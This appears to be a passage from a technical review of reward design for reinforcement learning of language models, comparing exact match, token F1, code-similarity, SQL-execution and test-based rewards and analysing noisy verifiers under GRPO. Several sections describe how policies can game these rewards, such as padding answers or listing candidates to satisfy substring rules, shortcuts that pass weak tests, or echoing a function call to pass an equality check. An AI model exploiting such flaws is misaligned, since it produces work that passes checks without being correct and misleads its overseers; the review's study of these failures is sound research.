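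The researchers suspect that exact match did poorly because every rollout scored zero in too many groups. Early in training, the model matched the reference in about 4.7% of rollouts. By the formula above, no more than 21% of groups of five would have had mixed rewards at that rate. At the highest match rate during training, about 21%, the limit would have been 69%. The researchers could not check their explanation directly because they did not record how much rewards varied within groups. Exact match produced the smallest updates with every seed, as expected if the explanation is right.

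Missing answers were again a large part of the difference, but this time the exact-match models had more of them. On the four datasets that need several facts, 22.8% of their rollouts ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with a floor. Among completed rollouts with two searches, the number at which all three did best, the exact-match models were right slightly more often (38.6%, compared with 37.8% and 34.1%).

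With seed 44, about 72% of rollouts had no valid answer at the start of training. By step 310, this had fallen to 1% with either F1 reward but only to 37% with exact match. Many of these rollouts had reached the limit of 8,192 tokens before the model answered. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that partial credit encourages the model to finish in time, while exact match gives a wrong answer the same reward as an unfinished rollout. Xu and colleagues blame this equal treatment for the collapse under F1, but it fits exact match better, because F1 gives some wrong answers partial credit.

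### Rising F1 and falling exact match

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) reports a run in which the two scores moved in opposite directions. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model read documents from a fixed collection and answered HotpotQA questions. The reward was the token F1 of its final answer, or −2 if the response was in the wrong format.

The reward also included an information-gain term for the reading steps. After the model read each document, this term measured how much more probable a frozen copy of the model now found the reference answer. It rewarded the choice of documents regardless of what the model answered, and its weight grew from 0.1 to 0.3 over the run.

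The results on 1,000 test questions, in percent, were:

| Step | Token F1 | Exact match | Answers with F1 above 0.5 | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 31.5 |
| 100 | 43.2 | 24.2 | 41.8 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 47.1 | 21.7 | 45.9 | 6.6 |
| 200 | 51.8 | 15.0 | 51.3 | 12.3 |

Between steps 100 and 200, F1 rose by 8.6 points while exact match fell by 9.2. Dou suggests that the model learned to find relevant evidence but that F1 did little to discourage approximate answers.

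Format errors explain only a small part of the fall. If answers in the right format had kept matching at the same rate as at step 100, the extra format errors would have lowered the score by about 2 points. The information-gain term is harder to rule out, because its weight was rising at the same time and there is no successful run without it. The groups also had only two rollouts, so the better of two near misses scoring 0.67 and 0.50 got the same advantage as an answer scoring 1.00 against one scoring 0.

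The exact-match figures look doubtful. At step 50, none of the 421 answers with an F1 above 0.5 matched exactly. Over the four checkpoints, the 1,811 answers with an F1 above 0.5 averaged 0.942, and 609 of them matched exactly, so the other 1,202 must have averaged 0.91. An answer that adds one word to a two-word reference scores 0.80, and HotpotQA's answers are mostly short, so many of the 1,202 must have had the same words as the reference. The exact-match program probably skipped part of the normalisation that the F1 program used. A change in punctuation or capital letters could then account for some of the fall.

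The paper's baseline run, which used the same F1 reward and format penalty without the information-gain term, is more informative about missing answers. Its F1 was 43.0% at step 50, but by step 100 the model gave no answer to 88.2% of the questions, and by step 150 every response broke the format.

Format errors rose from 21.1% to 90.5% even though a missing answer earned −2, a penalty twenty times as large as the one that worked for Xu and colleagues. When both rollouts in a group break the format, both earn −2 and their advantages are zero, so the penalty has no effect. That explains why the model could not recover, but not why errors rose in the first place, when many groups must still have contained a valid answer for comparison. Larger groups might have helped, since a single valid answer among eight would have received a large positive advantage.

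### Why the published rankings conflict

No two of the main comparisons used the same setup:

| Study | Model size | Algorithm | Runs per reward | Charge for a missing answer | Better reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 7B | Reinforce++ | 1 | 2 points, as a format error | F1 |
| Xu and colleagues | 3B and 7B | PPO | 1 for each model | none, except in F1+ | exact match |
| Jayadas and colleagues | 0.8B | GRPO | 3 | none, but the floor gives 0.1 for a valid format | F1 |

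Chance could account for much of the disagreement. Up to step 180, the three exact-match runs of Jayadas and colleagues differed by 5.2 points, although only the seed had changed. Exact match and F1 differed by only 3.1 points in the larger model of Xu and colleagues, and a single run per reward cannot establish a difference of that size if the larger model varies as much between seeds. Run length matters about as much, since the exact-match run with seed 44 gained 6.9 points after step 180.

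The prompt can change how often a model earns the exact-match reward. Before training, Jayadas and colleagues raised the small model's exact-match score more than sixfold by replacing a long system prompt with a short one. They then tried twelve variants, and the best raised it by a further 1.7 times. With the original prompt, exact match would have rewarded even fewer answers at the start of training. Xu and colleagues gained 1.9 points with the larger model by changing the prompt, more than they gained by changing the reward from exact match to F1 with penalties.

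Whether a reward's scale matters depends on the algorithm. Song and colleagues used rewards with different ranges, which may have mattered, but GRPO would have cancelled the difference. Even with GRPO, a small bonus such as the 0.1 floor can dominate when no answer in the group is right, as the evidence reward can in *SIGHT*.

Training curves therefore can't be compared across rewards. With seed 44, F1 with a floor reached the highest training reward of the three (0.358), but its best exact-match rate during training was the lowest (20.5%).

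Testing on a metric close to the reward does not explain the results of the two 2026 comparisons, because in each one the losing reward also lost on its own metric. The choice of metric matters more for *CIGPO* and *What Broke & Why*, where the two metrics disagree and nobody reports how many of the answers a person would accept.

How often a model matches the reference exactly may explain part of the pattern. F1 helped most when the small model rarely matched the reference. It trailed exact match by 0.9 points in Xu and colleagues' smaller model and by 3.1 in their larger one, which matched more often. It also did worse than exact match in *LoongRL*, where the model already answered most HotpotQA questions correctly before training. This is only a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways and Song and colleagues' result depends on an exact-match run that seems to have broken down.

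### An experiment that could separate the causes

The small-agent setup would be a good starting point because its runs take little compute. Four versions would cover exact match and F1, each with and without the 0.1 penalties for omitting a search or an answer, including the missing run of exact match with penalties. A fifth version would use plain exact match with 20 rollouts per question instead of five. At the model's initial match rate of 4.7%, this would raise the largest possible share of mixed groups from 21% to 62%.

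All five would need the same prompt, the same 0-to-1 scale for the answer reward, the same number of training steps and the same order of questions for each seed. Separate validation questions should be used to choose the checkpoint. In the existing study, F1 led exact match by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points with the three seeds, an average of 3.3 points with a standard error of about 1.8. Ten seeds would reduce the standard error to about 1 point if the runs vary as much as before.

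During training, the researchers would record answer length, the share of rollouts with an answer and the share of groups with mixed rewards. They should also count how many mixed groups contain a right answer, since F1 can give different rewards to wrong answers. For the final test, human graders would judge a sample of answers without knowing which reward produced them. They would separate right answers with extra detail from near misses and lists of candidates.

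Each explanation predicts a different result. If exact match does worse because too many groups have no signal, the larger groups should bring it close to F1. If unfinished rollouts are the main problem, the penalties should help exact match more than F1. If F1 itself causes answer avoidance, its runs without penalties should collapse more often over ten seeds. If F1 mainly changes the wording, its lead should shrink or disappear when people grade the answers.

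Jayadas and colleagues spent $120 to $140 on a run of about 312 steps. At that price, forty runs with groups of five rollouts would cost about $5,200. Ten runs with groups of 20 would cost about another $5,200 if the price rises in proportion to the number of rollouts. Repeating the four smaller-group versions with PPO and a seven-billion-parameter model would cost much more, but would show whether the ranking depends on the algorithm or model size.

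## What happens when code is rewarded for its text?

A training system can check a model's code by comparing it with a reference program, comparing its printed result with the expected one, or running it against tests. Comparing programs as text takes the least computation, but textual similarity doesn't reliably show whether two programs behave the same.

### How sequence similarity scores a program

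Some projects compare programs by sequence similarity, which Python's standard library provides in a class named `SequenceMatcher`. It finds the longest unbroken run of characters that two texts share, then searches the text on either side of that run in the same way until nothing more matches. If M is the number of matched characters and T is the combined length of the two texts, the score is

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{2M}{T}$$

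This is like token F1 with characters in place of words, except that the matched characters must come in the same order. Suppose a function should add two numbers and the reference is `return a + b`:

| Program | Correct for numbers? | Sequence similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `return a + b` | yes | 1.00 |
| `return a - b` | no | 0.92 |
| `return b + a` | yes | 0.83 |
| `return a` | no | 0.80 |
| `return sum([a, b])` | yes | 0.67 |

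The program that subtracts is wrong, but it scores 22/24 because it matches the reference in 11 of 12 characters. A correct program that swaps the variables matches only 10 characters and scores 20/24. The third correct program scores below both wrong programs.

Under GRPO, these small differences can reverse the update. If four rollouts subtract and four add correctly with the variables swapped, the wrong programs receive an advantage of +1 and the correct ones −1. Adding a perfect copy of the reference only partly helps. In a group with one perfect copy, four subtractions and three swapped additions, the advantages are +1.89, +0.38 and −1.13 respectively, so the update still reinforces subtraction and penalises the swapped additions.

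The penalty for a wrong character also shrinks as the text grows. A 200-character patch with a single wrong one-character operator still has a similarity of 0.995, even if that operator was the only thing the patch needed to fix.

### Training on real bug fixes

In *SWE-RL* (February 2025), Wei, Duchenne and colleagues used sequence similarity to train a model to repair software. Their data came from GitHub pull requests, in which developers propose changes to a project's code. They collected GitHub activity from January 2015 to August 2024, copied 4.6 million repositories and filtered these data down to about 11 million merged pull requests. From these they selected bug fixes linked to an issue, which is a written report of the problem. They excluded every repository that appears in their main test.

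For each problem, the model received the issue, the full contents of the files that the developers had changed, and some related files that they had not. The unchanged files were there because models in earlier experiments had learned to edit every file they were shown. The reward was

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the format is wrong}\\ \text{similarity}(\text{model's patch},\ \text{developers' patch}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

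A patch lists only the changes to a file. Most of a file stays the same when someone fixes a bug, so comparing whole files would give a high score to a model that changed nothing. Comparing patches would give that model a similarity of 0, because its patch would be empty.

The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO for 1,600 steps. Each step used 32 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of about 819,000 patches. Computing the reward did not require running any of them.

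The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues in which a project's own tests decide whether a patch works. A model could therefore not raise its test score just by imitating the developers' wording. In one comparison, each model received the files that needed changing and wrote a single repair. All figures are in percent:

| Model | Correct format | Issues repaired |
|---|---|---|
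| Original Llama model | 12.2 | 5.4 |
| Original model, 20 samples with majority vote | 44.6 | 16.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2 | 29.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on similarity | 95.6 | 34.8 |

Rewarding similarity to developers' patches did improve the model's ability to write working code, though much of the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% probably came from learning the format, since the original model rarely wrote a usable edit. The supervised model is a better comparison because it had nearly the same format accuracy. Wei and colleagues trained it on reasoning and edits generated from the same pull requests, mixed with general coding and conversation data. The model trained on similarity repaired 26 more of the 500 issues than the supervised model did. It also improved from 76.2% to 79.9% on HumanEval+, a test of short functions, while the supervised model fell to 73.2%.

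The paper's headline result of 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified also depended on running code. For each issue, the system generated 500 candidate patches and up to 30 tests meant to reproduce the bug, then used the test results to choose one patch. With 20 candidates instead of 500, the score was 33.6%.

### Why exact match on patches failed

Wei and colleagues also trained a version that earned 1 for a patch identical to the developers' patch and 0 for any other well-formed patch. At the end of training, its average reward was still about zero. It learned the format about as well as the main model but fixed fewer issues.

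Under GRPO, a group of well-formed patches that all score 0 has no effect on the weights. Badly formatted patches still scored −1, so the model could learn the format from mixed groups even though it almost never matched a reference.

The exact-match reward had hardly any false positives, since a patch identical to the developers' is correct whenever theirs is. It failed because most bugs have many correct fixes, so almost every correct patch went without a reward. A similarity reward sometimes scores a wrong patch above a right one, but it gave the model something to learn from. The same trade-off may explain why token F1 helped a small search agent that rarely matched its reference answers exactly.

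The experiment does not compare the similarity reward with one based on tests. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the model from exploring fixes that work equally well but are written differently.

### Similar words or similar meaning

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, an Nvidia report on reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of measuring how similar a generated patch is to the reference patch. For lexical similarity, they compared the text of the patches, following Wei and colleagues. For semantic similarity, they asked Kimi-Dev-72B, a language model for code, whether the two patches meant the same and used the probability of a "yes" as the score. Both measures gave 1 to an exact copy of the reference, 0 to a patch that changed nothing and −1 to one that could not be parsed.

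They also tried reward shaping that replaced every similarity below 0.5 with 0. All runs started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, which wrote four patches per issue. The table gives the average percentage of patches that worked and the percentage of issues with at least one working patch. The system either received the files that needed changing or worked with four files it had found itself.

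| Reward | Scores below 0.5 set to 0 | Right files: average | Right files: any of four | Found files: average | Found files: any of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 41.7 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
| Lexical | no | 42.6 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 54.0 |
| Lexical | yes | 42.8 | 58.0 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| Semantic | no | 43.0 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 56.4 |
| Semantic | yes | 42.9 | 57.0 | 42.1 | 56.8 |

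Shaping raised all four lexical similarity scores but had no consistent effect on semantic similarity. Wang and colleagues conclude that lexical similarity is an unreliable guide below 0.5, while the semantic score remains useful for patches that look quite different from the reference.

This is plausible, because even unrelated patches share common keywords and punctuation. Suppose the eight patches in a group have similarities between 0.20 and 0.45. Without shaping, the highest-scoring patch gets a positive advantage even if its overlap with the reference is accidental. With shaping, all eight score 0, so the group has no effect. Such groups may have been common, since the researchers kept a problem only if fewer than four of eight sampled patches had scored above 0.5.

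But the evidence is weak. Shaping raised the average for lexical similarity by 0.2 and 0.4 points, which is 4 and 8 more repairs in 2,000 attempts. Without shaping, semantic similarity beat lexical similarity by 0.4 and 1.1 points, or 8 and 22 repairs. The paper reports only one training run for each reward, so repeating the runs could change the rewards' ranking.

A threshold also fails to correct the worst scoring errors. The subtraction in the example above scores 0.92 and still gets the full reward, while a correct fix written in another style may score below 0.5 and get none.

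For their final models, Wang and colleagues chose the semantic reward without shaping, even though it requires a large model to score most patches. Training with this reward raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 39.6% to 43.1% and the main 8-billion-parameter model's score from 31.6% to 37.2%.

### Adding syntax and data flow

Another way to allow for different wording is to compare the structure of two programs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, did this for security flaws in C and C++ code, where many datasets lack the tests and build environments needed to run a repair. Their reward is the average of four scores:

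- BLEU, which measures how many short runs of tokens the repair shares with the reference;
- the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also occur in the repair;
- the share of the reference's data dependencies, which record how values pass between variables, that also occur in the repair;
- the similarity of the two control-flow graphs, which record the order in which statements can run.

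A repair that a parser cannot read scores 0.

BLEU has the same weakness as sequence similarity. If it counted only single tokens and pairs, the incorrect `return a - b` would share three of four tokens and one of three pairs with `return a + b`, for a score of 0.50. The correct `return b + a` would share all four tokens but no pairs, for a score of 0. Comparing data flow corrects the second error, because the sum depends on both variables in either order. But the difference also depends on both variables, so data flow cannot distinguish addition from subtraction.

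Yang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on BLEU alone, then continued training it on all four scores. The second stage raised CodeBLEU by a relative 7.67%. That gain probably overstates the benefit of the new reward, since the model also had more training. CodeBLEU combines token overlap with syntax and data flow, so the test closely resembled the reward.

A human study gives more independent evidence about the finished system. Four experts rated 309 repairs from 1 to 5 for how closely their meaning matched the reference. The researchers counted a score of at least 3 as a workable draft, and 58% of the trained model's repairs met that standard, compared with 50% of GPT-4o's. Only 31 of the trained model's repairs, or 10%, received a 5. The study did not compare the two rewards, and nobody ran the repairs to check whether they removed the flaw.

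### Matching a printed result

Comparing programs' outputs instead of their text avoids penalizing equivalent programs that are written differently, but the comparison needs to be strict. A substring check has the same weakness on outputs as on short answers to questions. If the expected result is "5", it accepts "15" and the message "error on line 5". Requiring a whole-word match would reject "15" but still accept the error message.

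The code-training projects described below check for equality or compare values instead. In output prediction, the model receives a program and an input and must predict what the program will print. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes a reward of +1 for the right output and −1 for a wrong one, with a tolerance of 0.00001 for decimal numbers. Strong language models wrote the programs as solutions to competition problems. The aim is for a model to simulate its own programs when it later solves such problems.

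String matching works better as a reward for predicting a program's output than for answering ordinary questions, because a program without random behaviour has only one output for a given input, and running it once produces a reliable reference. The model can still earn the reward by guessing, and if a function returns only true or false, a random guess is right half the time. *ExecVerify* (2026) therefore supplements the output reward with questions about the steps the program takes and the values of its variables.

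Text matching may also reject a correct answer that is written differently, such as "5.0" for "5". *ASTOR* (2026) avoids this by inserting the prediction into a line of code that checks whether it equals the function's result, then running that line. In Python, 5 and 5.0 are equal, so both pass. However, if the software accepts any expression as a prediction, the model could write the function call itself, and the check would pass because it compares the function's result with itself. The software can prevent this by accepting only plain values.

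Running code is more useful when the model must predict an input from an output. For example, an absolute-value function returns 3 for both 3 and −3, so comparing the prediction with a stored input of 3 would reject −3, which is also correct. *ExecVerify* and *ASTOR* both run the function on the predicted input and check the result.

### Text and results in database queries

A model learning to write SQL database queries can be graded by comparing either the query's text or its result with a reference. *ReEx-SQL* (2025) uses both, with one reward for a query identical to the reference and another for a query that returns the same result. According to *Progress-SQL* (2026), an earlier system called Reasoning-SQL also rewards a query for the table and column names, and the pairs of neighbouring words, that it shares with the reference.

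Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and Fauqueur (2025), in *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning*, compared four rewards and found that string similarity worked best on its own. They trained two models, a compressed eight-billion-parameter Llama and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen, on queries from the dataset BIRD. They tested them on BIRD and on CRT-QA, a set of questions about tables. The scores, in percent, were:

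| Model | Test | Before reinforcement learning | String similarity | String similarity and judge | All four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | BIRD | 4.7 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Llama | CRT-QA | 43.7 | 51.7 | 54.8 | 55.3 |
| Qwen | BIRD | 9.5 | 9.1 | 10.8 | 15.5 |
| Qwen | CRT-QA | 45.2 | 54.3 | 55.0 | 56.1 |

Stoisser and colleagues suggest that graded similarity helps early in training, when few queries are correct, but can hurt performance later if it is the only reward. Their results for Qwen fit this, since its BIRD score did not improve when string similarity was the only reward but rose by 6 points with all four rewards.

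One of the four rewards is called "execution-based", but it came from OpenAI's o3-mini counting the changes needed to turn one query into the other. The same model also judged the test answers because the researchers lacked full access to the databases. Since neither the training rewards nor the reported scores came from running the queries, their result does not show that string similarity trains better than execution.

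Most execution rewards run the model's query and the reference query on the same database and give 1 if the results match. *DualSQL* (2026) notes that the usual method first turns each result into a set of values. A set ignores repetition, so a query that returns "Paris" twice matches one that returns it once. If the set contains separate cells instead of whole rows, a result that swaps Alice's and Bob's ages also matches the correct one. *DualSQL* proposes a stricter comparison that looks for the best matching between the two results.

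Execution rewards can also be too sparse. *Think2SQL* (2025) points out that smaller models often score zero until a query is exactly right, and uses partial credit for results that contain some of the requested cells. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) gives partial credit for overlap with the correct result and a much larger reward for a complete match, which limits the incentive to settle for a nearly correct answer.

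A flawed query can still return the right result. *Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example question "How many female students are enrolled?" A query that joins an unnecessary table of courses gets full credit because it returns the same count as the reference on the paper's example database. On a database where some students take several courses, the same query might count them more than once. A query that is right except for writing "Female" where the database has "F" scores 0, the same as a completely wrong one.

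They measure whether a reward R can discourage an error e by comparing average rewards with and without it:

$$\mathrm{RES}(R,e)=\left|\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid \text{error present}]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid \text{error absent}]\,\right|$$

If the difference is zero, queries with the error receive the same average advantage as queries without it, and training does not systematically remove the error. In a simulation of GRPO, unnecessary joins that never changed the result were still at their initial rate of 20% after 2,000 steps. Wrong filter conditions, most of which did change the result, fell from 30% to 0.4%. The simulation adjusted two error probabilities and did not train a language model, so it illustrates the argument but does not test it on real queries.

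Adding a reward for shared text might not fix this. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues note that a correct and an incorrect join condition may differ by only a few tokens, so the two would get almost the same overlap score.

### What running tests adds

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It is still a comparison of outputs, but the model has to write a program that produces them, and several inputs make accidental matches less likely. With the addition function, three tests give these results:

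| Program | 5 and 0 should give 5 | 2 and 2 should give 4 | 2 and 3 should give 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return a + b` | pass | pass | pass |
| `return b + a` | pass | pass | pass |
| `return sum([a, b])` | pass | pass | pass |
| `return a - b` | pass | fail | fail |
| `return a * b` | fail | pass | fail |
| `return 5` | pass | fail | pass |

All three correct programs pass the tests, however they are written. Each test accepts at least one wrong program, but together the tests reject all three wrong programs. The tests would still accept a program that stored these three answers and returned 0 for every other input.

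*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) defines two common ways to turn test results into a reward. The first gives a reward of 1 only if the program passes every test. The second gives the share of tests passed, so `return 5` would earn 0.67 here. The choice resembles the one between exact match and token F1. In *BOOSTAPR*, a study of program repair, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the all-or-nothing reward gives a patch that passes 99% of the tests no more credit than one with broken syntax. Rewarding the share of tests passed avoids this problem but gives credit to some programs that do not work.

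### The cost of running programs

Besides processing time, running a project's tests requires installing the right version of the project and everything it depends on, usually in an isolated container. Wang and colleagues report that managing these containers had limited earlier repair training to about 10,000 problems, while Wei and colleagues could select theirs from 11 million pull requests. *SWE-RM* (2025) also cites the resources needed to run code as a limit on the scale of training.

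Programs for competition problems are easier to run because they need only an input and a processor, but checking many of them still takes time. When Wang and colleagues trained on such problems, each batch had 128 problems and eight programs per problem. Checking all 1,024 programs took 1,172 seconds, or about 1.1 seconds per program. Running the checks alongside other work reduced the time per batch to 416 seconds. The software also needs a time limit for programs that never finish. *ASTOR* allows ten seconds per test, so a program in an endless loop could take 200 seconds to fail 20 tests one after another.

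### When weak tests accept wrong programs

A test suite can check only the cases it covers. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) states that a reward from tests is reliable only if the suite is complete and its expected outputs are trustworthy. Few real suites are complete. *SWE-RM* warns that most training sets for software engineering come from automated pipelines that don't check the quality of the tests.

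*SWE-TRACE* (2026) distinguishes incomplete tests from unstable ones. Incomplete tests may accept a patch that breaks code they do not cover. Unstable tests may pass on one run and fail on the next on the same code, so under GRPO they can give identical patches opposite advantages. *SWE-TRACE* also warns that a model may learn shortcuts that satisfy the tests without solving the issue, which is the same danger as padding an answer to satisfy a substring rule.

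Wang and colleagues tried to reduce these errors before training on competition problems. They removed problems whose tests covered too few unusual cases and problems that a simple comparison of outputs could not grade, such as those that need a special checking program. For example, a problem that asks for any route through a maze may have many right outputs, so comparing with one stored route would reject most of them. After also removing problems that were too easy or too hard, they had 9,800 left. They then gave a reward of 1 only to programs that passed every test.

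### Software-engineering training in 2026

The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) found that tests were still the most common source of reward for software tasks by January 2026, and that rewards based on preferences between answers were growing fastest. It recommends running code wherever that takes few resources, and checking any substitute against later success.

Projects now often combine tests with scores that take less computation. *BOOSTAPR* first ran patches against tests, then used the results to train one model that scores a whole patch and another that estimates which edited lines matter most. These two models supplied the rewards during reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified, 22.9 percentage points more than before training.

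That is close to the 41.0% that Wei and colleagues reached with text similarity and a model more than twice as large. In a similar comparison by Wang and colleagues, their 14-billion-parameter model, whose repair training used semantic similarity, scored 43.1%, while DeepSWE-32B, trained by running patches, scored 42.2%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward, because the systems also differ in their base models, training data and methods for producing a patch. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined 66 systems in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* and warn that scores on the same benchmark often come from different conditions, including the strength of the tests. A fair comparison would train one model on the same issues with each reward, then judge both versions with tests not used to train either.

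## When does an error-prone reward still teach the right thing?

String rules, test suites and judge models all misgrade some answers, but a policy can improve despite many such errors. Whether it does depends largely on which answers they misgrade. The simplest case is a rule whose errors are unrelated to an answer's wording.

### Errors unrelated to wording

Suppose a rule accepts each wrong answer with probability a and rejects each right answer with probability b. A wrong answer then has an expected reward of a, and a right one has an expected reward of 1 − b. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, combine the two cases in one formula, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

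$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]=a+(1-a-b)\,c$$

If the policy answers a question correctly with probability q, its expected reward on that question is a + (1 − a − b)q. Training adjusts the model's weights in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. This direction is the gradient, written ∇. Because a and b are constants,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]=(1-a-b)\,\nabla q$$

The right-hand side is the update that a perfect rule would give, multiplied by 1 − a − b. When a + b is below 1, the expected update is smaller but keeps its direction. When the sum is 1, the expected update is zero, and when the sum is above 1, the update reverses and training makes right answers less common.

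Statisticians call the factor 1 − a − b Youden's index, or J. In EVOUNA, the rules accepted about 4% of the wrong answers to Natural Questions and rejected about 20% of the right ones. If those errors had been unrelated to wording, J would be 0.76, and the average update would be about three-quarters as long as with an error-free reward. Even a rule with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 gives an average update in the right direction, but its J is only 0.1, so random variation between batches could easily obscure the signal.

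A reward can agree with people often and still not have a useful J. On ListQA, a rule that rejected every answer would have agreed with the graders about 72% of the time. Its a is 0 and its b is 1, so J is zero and a policy would learn nothing from it.

J can also vary between questions. When the reference answer is wrong, as with "K'iche'" for Mexico's largest ethnic group, exact match rejects every right answer, so b is 1 and J equals −a. If the policy sometimes answers "K'iche'", training on this question reinforces the mistake, even if the dataset's average J is high.

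### What the group average and standard deviation change

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward. This removes the constant a, which raises the expected reward of every answer equally. Cai and colleagues prove that the subtraction preserves the expected direction of the update and multiplies its length by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. The factor is 7/8 for a group of eight, and it is below 1 because each rollout's own reward is part of the mean.

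Their proof does not cover the next step, in which GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. For a single question, though, the expected direction survives that step as well. When errors are unrelated to wording, an answer's expected advantage depends only on whether it is right, and rollouts that pass always have higher advantages than rollouts that fail in the same group. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the average difference between right and wrong answers in large groups:

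$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{right}]-\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{wrong}]=\frac{J}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{s(1-s)},\qquad s=a+Jq$$

Here s is the share of answers that pass, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Errors thus affect the update through both J and σ. For groups of eight, averaging over every possible number of passing rollouts gives these differences:

| Chance of a right answer | No errors | a = 0.04, b = 0.20 | a = 0.20, b = 0.04 |
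|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.33 | 1.74 | 1.51 |
| 50% | 1.86 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 90% | 2.33 | 1.51 | 1.74 |

J is 0.76 in both columns with errors, but the loss of signal differs between them. On hard questions few answers pass, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it enlarges the update. False positives make passes more common, which raises the standard deviation and makes the enlargement smaller. False negatives have the same effect on easy questions, where few answers fail.

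The division also changes how much each question counts within a batch. Every question with a positive J still pushes the model toward right answers to that question, but the combined update may differ somewhat in direction from the one a perfect rule would give.

### One wrong verdict in a group of eight

A single wrong verdict can have a much larger effect than these averages suggest. If one of eight wrong answers is marked correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. The signs reverse if one of eight right answers is marked wrong. With correct verdicts, all the advantages would be zero in both cases.

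The same mistake does less damage in an evenly divided group. With four right and four wrong answers, accepting a wrong one changes its advantage from −1.00 to +0.77, a shift of 1.77 instead of 2.65. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) similarly reports up to 60% extra distortion in unbalanced groups.

Lone false positives are common on very hard questions. Suppose the policy is right 1% of the time, and the rule accepts any particular wrong answer 4% of the time (a = 0.04) and rejects a right one 20% of the time (b = 0.20). Then 28% of the groups with no right answer still contain at least one rewarded answer, and about five of every six rewarded answers are wrong. The expected update still favours the right answer, because it passes far more often than any particular wrong answer. The accidental rewards go to different wrong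 answers in different groups, so they largely cancel over many groups. If the rule accepts the same kind of wrong answer every time, that kind gets an advantage of +2.65 whenever it is the only one to pass, and these updates accumulate.

Errors can also affect a whole group at once. When an alias list lacks the phrasing that all eight rollouts use, the rule rejects all of them, and the group has no effect on the weights. This wastes the question but does not teach anything false. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a measured intraclass correlation of 0.53 for such failures across the eight rollouts for a question, where 0 means that failures are no more alike within groups than between them. Some of this correlation may arise because hard questions produce more failures.

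When all eight answers in a group pass, every advantage is zero, so the group neither raises nor lowers the policy's share of padded answers. If one fails, the other seven each get an advantage of +0.38, whether they are concise or padded. The pressure toward padding comes from groups in which padding makes the difference between passing and failing, and groups of answers to easy questions do not counter it.

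### Why matching errors are not random

A string rule always gives the same result for the same two strings, so its chance of error on any particular answer is either 0 or 1. The rates a and b are averages over the policy's current answers, and they change when the policy changes its wording.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is right, and it stays constant throughout training. A systematic error depends on the content of the question and the response, such as a keyword or how close a number is to the reference, so the policy may learn to trigger or avoid it. By this definition, string matching errors are systematic.

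Cai and colleagues show what their own formula leaves out in that case. Let w be the weight that the update gives to a response because of its verdict, and let G be the change in the model's weights that would make the response more probable. Among responses that are equally correct,

$$\mathbb{E}[wG\mid c]=\mathbb{E}[w\mid c]\,\mathbb{E}[G\mid c]+\mathrm{Cov}(w,G\mid c)$$

The covariance at the end is zero if the errors are unrelated to wording. But if, for example, the rule accepts wrong lists of names more often than wrong single names, the covariance is nonzero and the update makes lists more probable even though they are no more correct. Cai and colleagues suggest checking whether superficial features of a response predict the verifier's decisions. Under substring match, the number of names in an answer is an obvious feature to check.

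Systematic false negatives are usually less harmful than systematic false positives, because the policy can often avoid them by rewording a right answer, whereas false positives reward it for wrong answers. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, while systematic false positives could halt it or destroy what the model had learned.

Some false negatives leave no way out. If the reference itself is wrong, no rewording of the right answer will match it.

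### A policy with two styles of answer

A rule can be informative about every style of answer and still make the policy worse. Suppose the policy answers hard questions with either one short name or a long list, and training uses substring match. A list is actually right only if it clearly identifies the correct name as the answer.

| Style | Right | a | b | J | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
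| Short answers | 40% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Long lists | 10% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Given the shares of right and wrong answers, short answers earn an expected reward of 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.33, and lists earn 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.64. Lists earn almost twice as much, although a user would find them right only a quarter as often.

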